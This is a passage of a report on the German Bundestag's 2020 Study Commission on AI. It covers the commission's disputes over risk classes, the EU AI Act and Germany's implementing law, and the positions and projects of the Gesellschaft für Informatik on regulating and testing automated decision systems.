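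Hannah Bast, Aljoscha Burchardt, Boris Hollas and Sami Haddadin did not sign any of the three dissents either. They may still have disagreed with the majority on other points, since the report contains 68 other dissents. Krüger signed twice with the CDU/CSU, but Burchardt, the other expert from DFKI, did not join him.

The summary's chapter on regulation has no dissent attached, although the controversy over risk classes appears there. Both sides could presumably accept a sentence that recorded their disagreement without resolving it.

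### What became of the question

The European Union has since decided in favour of risk levels. Its *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), known in English as the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* describes four levels in the Act: systems with minimal or no risk, systems with transparency duties, high-risk systems and prohibited systems.

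The AI Act's high-risk level combines both approaches from the German dispute. One annex lists sensitive uses across many fields, including targeting job advertisements and filtering applications. Zweig had placed such systems in the middle of her scale. Another annex refers to existing European product law, such as the rules on medical devices and machinery, and so builds on the rules of each sector. The Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which have many uses. Neither approach from the 2020 dispute clearly covered these models, because both judged risk by the application.

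It is still hard to know how heavy the burden will be. The appliedAI Institute, which classified the riskiest uses of 628 German AI start-ups, writes that nobody can yet reliably estimate what share of AI uses in Germany falls into each of the four levels.

By early December 2026 the AI Act applied only in part. The bans had taken effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates to July 2026, postponed them. The Council of the EU's statement on the amendment, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form has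 covered new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older ones had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. Its implementing law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from 22 July 2026. A week later, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal agency for telecommunications, energy and other networks, announced the law's entry into force.

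According to a speech published by the Bundesregierung, the law leaves much of the supervision with existing market surveillance authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur coordinates them through a new competence centre and receives complaints from the public. It is also responsible wherever the law names no more specific authority, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*. This arrangement resembles what the Study Commission and the Data Ethics Commission had recommended. But the AI Act itself generally makes the authorities for regulated products responsible for the AI in them, so the resemblance is not evidence that either commission influenced the law.

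The *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) sets out several additions that the Bundestag's digital committee made to the bill. One is a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which is far narrower than the register of all ADM systems that GI proposed in 2018. Another requires the government to evaluate the new supervisory structure within 18 months, and again within three years. The first evaluation is therefore due by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply.

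## What did GI itself say about the commission and its report?

A limited search found no public comments by GI, its president or its divisions on the Study Commission's creation in 2018, its interim results in 2019 and 2020, or its final report. The search did not cover GI's news archive or its notices in the magazine *Informatik Spektrum*. The notices take up nine pages of the first issue of 2021, according to the bibliographic entry *Mitteilungen der GI im Informatik Spektrum 1/2021* (2021), so a short comment could easily exist there.

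The missing statement is not evidence that GI approved or disapproved of the report, because GI had no seat on the commission and no duty to respond.

Some other associations did write about the commission while it was at work. The internet industry association eco issued a press release, *Enquête Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), on 3 June 2019, the day of the public discussion on AI and ethics. It asked for political support for AI in German business. Norbert Pohlmann, an eco board member, had taken part in the discussion as an expert. FIfF, the computer scientists' association that had hosted Burchardt's panel, printed an article by a contributor whom the project group on the state had invited to discuss AI and external security. Both associations had a personal link to a particular meeting, which gave them an obvious occasion to write.

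### The press release of 28 October 2020

On the day Schäuble received the final report, GI published a press release that does not mention the Study Commission. In the release, *Informatik-Vereinigungen begrüßen Empfehlungen des Wissenschaftsrats* (2020), GI and two associations of university computer science departments welcomed advice on the future of computer science from the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises the federal and state governments on science policy.

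GI's president, Hannes Federrath, said that the Wissenschaftsrat had taken up many of GI's demands, including a stronger position for computing as a school subject and a massive increase in university staff, because student numbers had risen so much. He also accepted criticism of the high dropout rate among computing students and promised that GI would work on it.

Some of this overlaps with the Study Commission's report. The commission also wanted more permanent capacity at universities, but for basic research, while Federrath was worried about teaching. GI and the commission differed more on schools. The commission's main recommendations treated AI largely as a topic for mathematics, science and technology classes, whereas GI wanted to strengthen computing itself. GI therefore had grounds for at least one objection to the report, although nothing in the release suggests that Federrath had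 the report in mind.

Norbert Ritter, who chaired the association of university faculties, welcomed compulsory teaching in computing degrees on the social side of technology. His position is close to the commission's support for a professional ethics for developers, but he was speaking for the faculties, not GI.

### Ten questions from a jury

In 2019, GI ran a project called #KI50 on the past, present and future of AI in Germany. It was part of the federal research ministry's science year on AI, and GI wanted it to demystify AI for the public. On 21 November, four weeks before the Study Commission's first interim summaries, a jury of 18 specialists from several disciplines published ten questions for future AI research.

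Anyone, including GI members, could propose a question online, and the jury, chaired by GI's vice-president, Christine Regitz, chose from the proposals. In Gesellschaft für Informatik's *KI-Fachleute benennen 10 Zukunftsfragen der KI-Entwicklung im Wissenschaftsjahr 2019* (2019), she says the questions should encourage people to think about the opportunities and risks of AI. The questions are not GI demands, and they do not show which answers GI would have preferred.

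The Study Commission's report has something to say on each of them, though sometimes not much.

| #KI50 question, shortened | Closest point in the Study Commission's report |
|---|---|
| How can users understand automated decisions? | Traceable systems, with the strictest requirements for public administration |
| How can we make AI safe and rule out critical malfunctions? | Special requirements for high-risk applications |
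| How do we prevent surveillance by the state and business? | Data protection in balance with innovation; possibly a ban on re-identifying people in anonymised data |
| Which decisions may AI make automatically, and on what conditions? | Full automation by authorities only where a statute allows it and prescribes the outcome |
| How can we combine different forms of machine learning efficiently? | One project group's interest in hybrid systems |
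| How can we prevent discrimination by machines? | Regular checks of authorities' ADM systems that affect fundamental rights |
| How can AI use fewer resources? | A model curriculum for writing energy-saving AI software |
| How can we define uniform quality criteria and check them? | One project group's idea of an international classification; no agreement on general risk classes |
| Who is morally and legally responsible for automated decisions? | No urgent need for new liability law, but standards for tracing what happened |
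| How can more people learn the basics of AI? | AI skills from school onwards |

The jury and the commission came closest on automated decisions. The jury asked for conditions, and the commission set some, at least for public authorities. They were much further apart on hybrid systems, because the jury was interested in efficiency and the project group in transparency. On uniform quality criteria, the commission could not settle a closely related question, whether one scheme could cover AI in every sector.

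The jury and the commission agreed about which subjects mattered, but this does not show that the jury influenced the commission. Zweig had spoken about the problems of learning systems at the commission's retreat more than a year before the jury published its list, and the Data Ethics Commission had published its proposals a month before the list.

### The study on algorithmic decisions

GI's most detailed proposals for controlling AI are in the 2018 study for the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, the one whose call for a general register Krafft and Zweig rejected. Lawyers and computer scientists from GI's specialist group on legal informatics wrote the study and presented it to the justice and consumer minister, Katarina Barley. It is a commissioned expert study rather than a resolution by GI's members, but GI's managing director, Daniel Krupka, promoted it publicly.

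The study dealt with automated decisions that affect consumers, such as those on loans, job offers and insurance premiums. Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Verbraucher-Scoring in der digitalen Welt* describes two problems the group planned to examine. The first was discrimination, where the group would work out which criteria the law forbids, such as religion or sexual orientation in hiring, and how software might come to use them. The second was correctness, or the conditions under which a machine's decision counts as right.

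These questions were hard to discuss because lawyers and computer scientists use the same words differently. Krupka says in DMEXCO's *AI*, an article published by a digital marketing trade fair, that the two professions do not mean the same thing by "error". The difference matters because a program can calculate a score exactly as its developers intended and still treat an applicant unlawfully. The group had to agree on a vocabulary first.

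Erich Schweighofer of the University of Vienna, the group's spokesman, wanted regulation in two steps. Lawmakers would first set rules for testing ADM systems and evaluating the tests. Once suitable procedures had a legal basis, operators would have to test their systems sufficiently and check them for errors and discrimination before using them. The order makes sense because a company cannot comply with a duty to test if nobody has defined an adequate test. The group also recommended certification.

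How far the Study Commission agreed with Schweighofer is debatable. On Schröder's reading of the final report, their positions were very close. But Schweighofer's duty to test would have covered a lender's scoring software, while the commission's approach would have imposed special requirements on it only if lending counted as high-risk.

The group and the commission disagreed more clearly about institutions. GI's group recommended that the state build expertise on algorithmic decisions, possibly in a "digital agency" (Digitalagentur). According to GI's summary, the agency would mainly advise decision-makers in companies, public administration and politics, and inform the public. According to DMEXCO's article, it would also have a role in regulation. The Study Commission preferred to leave supervision mostly to the authorities for each sector. An agency that only gave advice could have worked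 alongside those authorities, much like the competence centre that the Data Ethics Commission proposed, so the disagreement is serious only if the agency was also meant to regulate.

Krupka said that many of the necessary laws already existed and might only need adapting in individual cases, which is almost exactly the commission's view. He thought the hardest part would be finding people who knew the subject well enough, and that there were too few of them. His point applies to both designs, perhaps more to the commission's, since every sector authority would need such people.

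According to GI's summary, results from the study went into the consumer council's own report on scoring. There is no comparable statement linking the study to the Study Commission's report.

### Testing AI at work

GI worked directly with Zweig's university, the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, on the ExamAI project. GI coordinated the project from March 2020 to November 2021, so it began while Zweig was still on the commission. GI's English-language project page, *ExamAI*, lists the other partners as Saarland University, the software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The federal labour ministry funded the project.

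The team worked through eleven use cases to find effective ways to test, audit and certify AI in industrial production and human resources. The factory cases included self-driving vehicles and robots that work next to people, both of which could injure someone if they malfunctioned. The human resources cases included software that assesses CVs or runs background checks on applicants. The team also studied technical standards and existing law, and published its recommendations in two policy briefs. KAN's *ExamAI*, a notice from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, praises the final report as competently prepared.

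GI lists three papers co-written by Zweig among the project's publications. One is the article with the revised risk model. Another, on how to assure the fairness of algorithmic decisions, has a co-author, Adler, who also wrote several of the project's papers on safety. The title of the third is about why "we" need to be bots, and the paper covers the obstacles to detecting bias in recommendation systems. Krüger's university was also Saarland, but he is not an author on any of the English-language papers on GI's list.

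ExamAI and the Study Commission agreed that AI at work needed attention, and both thought standards could help. In September 2020, the commission's project group on work, education and research wrote that AI was changing too fast and had too many uses for the state to settle everything itself. According to the Bundestag's summary, the state should concentrate on basic conditions and enable those who set norms to act. These could be standards bodies, but in a chapter on work they could equally be employers and unions.

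The human resources cases also covered a gap in the commission's recommendations. The proposed duty to check for discrimination applied only to public authorities, but most employers are private companies. ExamAI examined how to test the software these employers use.

The project's findings came too late for the Study Commission to use. The trade site BigData-Insider reported on the eleven use cases on 8 December 2020, almost six weeks after the handover. Near the end of the project, the team also assessed the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which did not yet exist when the Study Commission finished.

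GI also promoted AI. In April 2019, it announced AI2Ynet, a platform funded by the economics ministry to encourage medium-sized companies to use AI. Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Innovationsplattform soll Einsatz von KI im Mittelstand stärken* (2019) names two partners, the research centre FZI and the technology centre EICT. GI was therefore working on both halves of the commission's task, the economic potential of AI and its control, and three ministries were funding the work or running the programme around it.

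### How others received the report

On the day of the handover, Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, called the report a mammoth work that would remain useful for reference (Bitkom, 2020). He firmly rejected separate regulation for AI. Where companies used AI in high-risk areas, he wanted lawmakers to build on each sector's existing rules and authorities, which was largely the commission's own compromise. He went further than the commission's majority on data, wanting to replace the principle of collecting as little as possible with "data availability" and "data sovereignty".

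Röspel, who had helped produce the report as an SPD member of the commission, judged it mainly by what it said about work. He listed recommendations that his group had secured, including stronger co-determination in companies, more research on how AI affects the labour market, and a debate about the future of social insurance. He also thought that AI frightened many people and that the commission had helped make the discussion more factual.

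Bülchmann (2021) discussed the report from a civil liberties perspective in *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie*, a two-page comment in the journal *Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management*. Bülchmann asked whether AI was a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom, a concern similar to the #KI50 question about surveillance.

The left-wing weekly *Jungle World* was openly critical. In *Nicht besonders clever*, Hoffmann (2020) reported that every parliamentary group approved the report except the Left, which abstained. Petra Sitte explained that the report defined Europe's development only as a competition with the United States and China, and lacked proposals for basing AI on different social and democratic values. Hoffmann does not say how the experts voted, so the abstention is not evidence of Zweig's view.

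Hoffmann complained that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. This is fair for the digital tax, which the media group suggested without saying what it should look like. But it is too harsh overall, because regular checks of authorities' ADM systems for discrimination would be a concrete measure.

She also regretted that the members could not agree on an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms that the SPD had wanted to protect against discrimination in lending and hiring. Computer scientists had not agreed on this either. GI's expert group had recommended certification and compulsory tests before use, which is close to what the SPD wanted, while Krafft and Zweig had rejected such a body.
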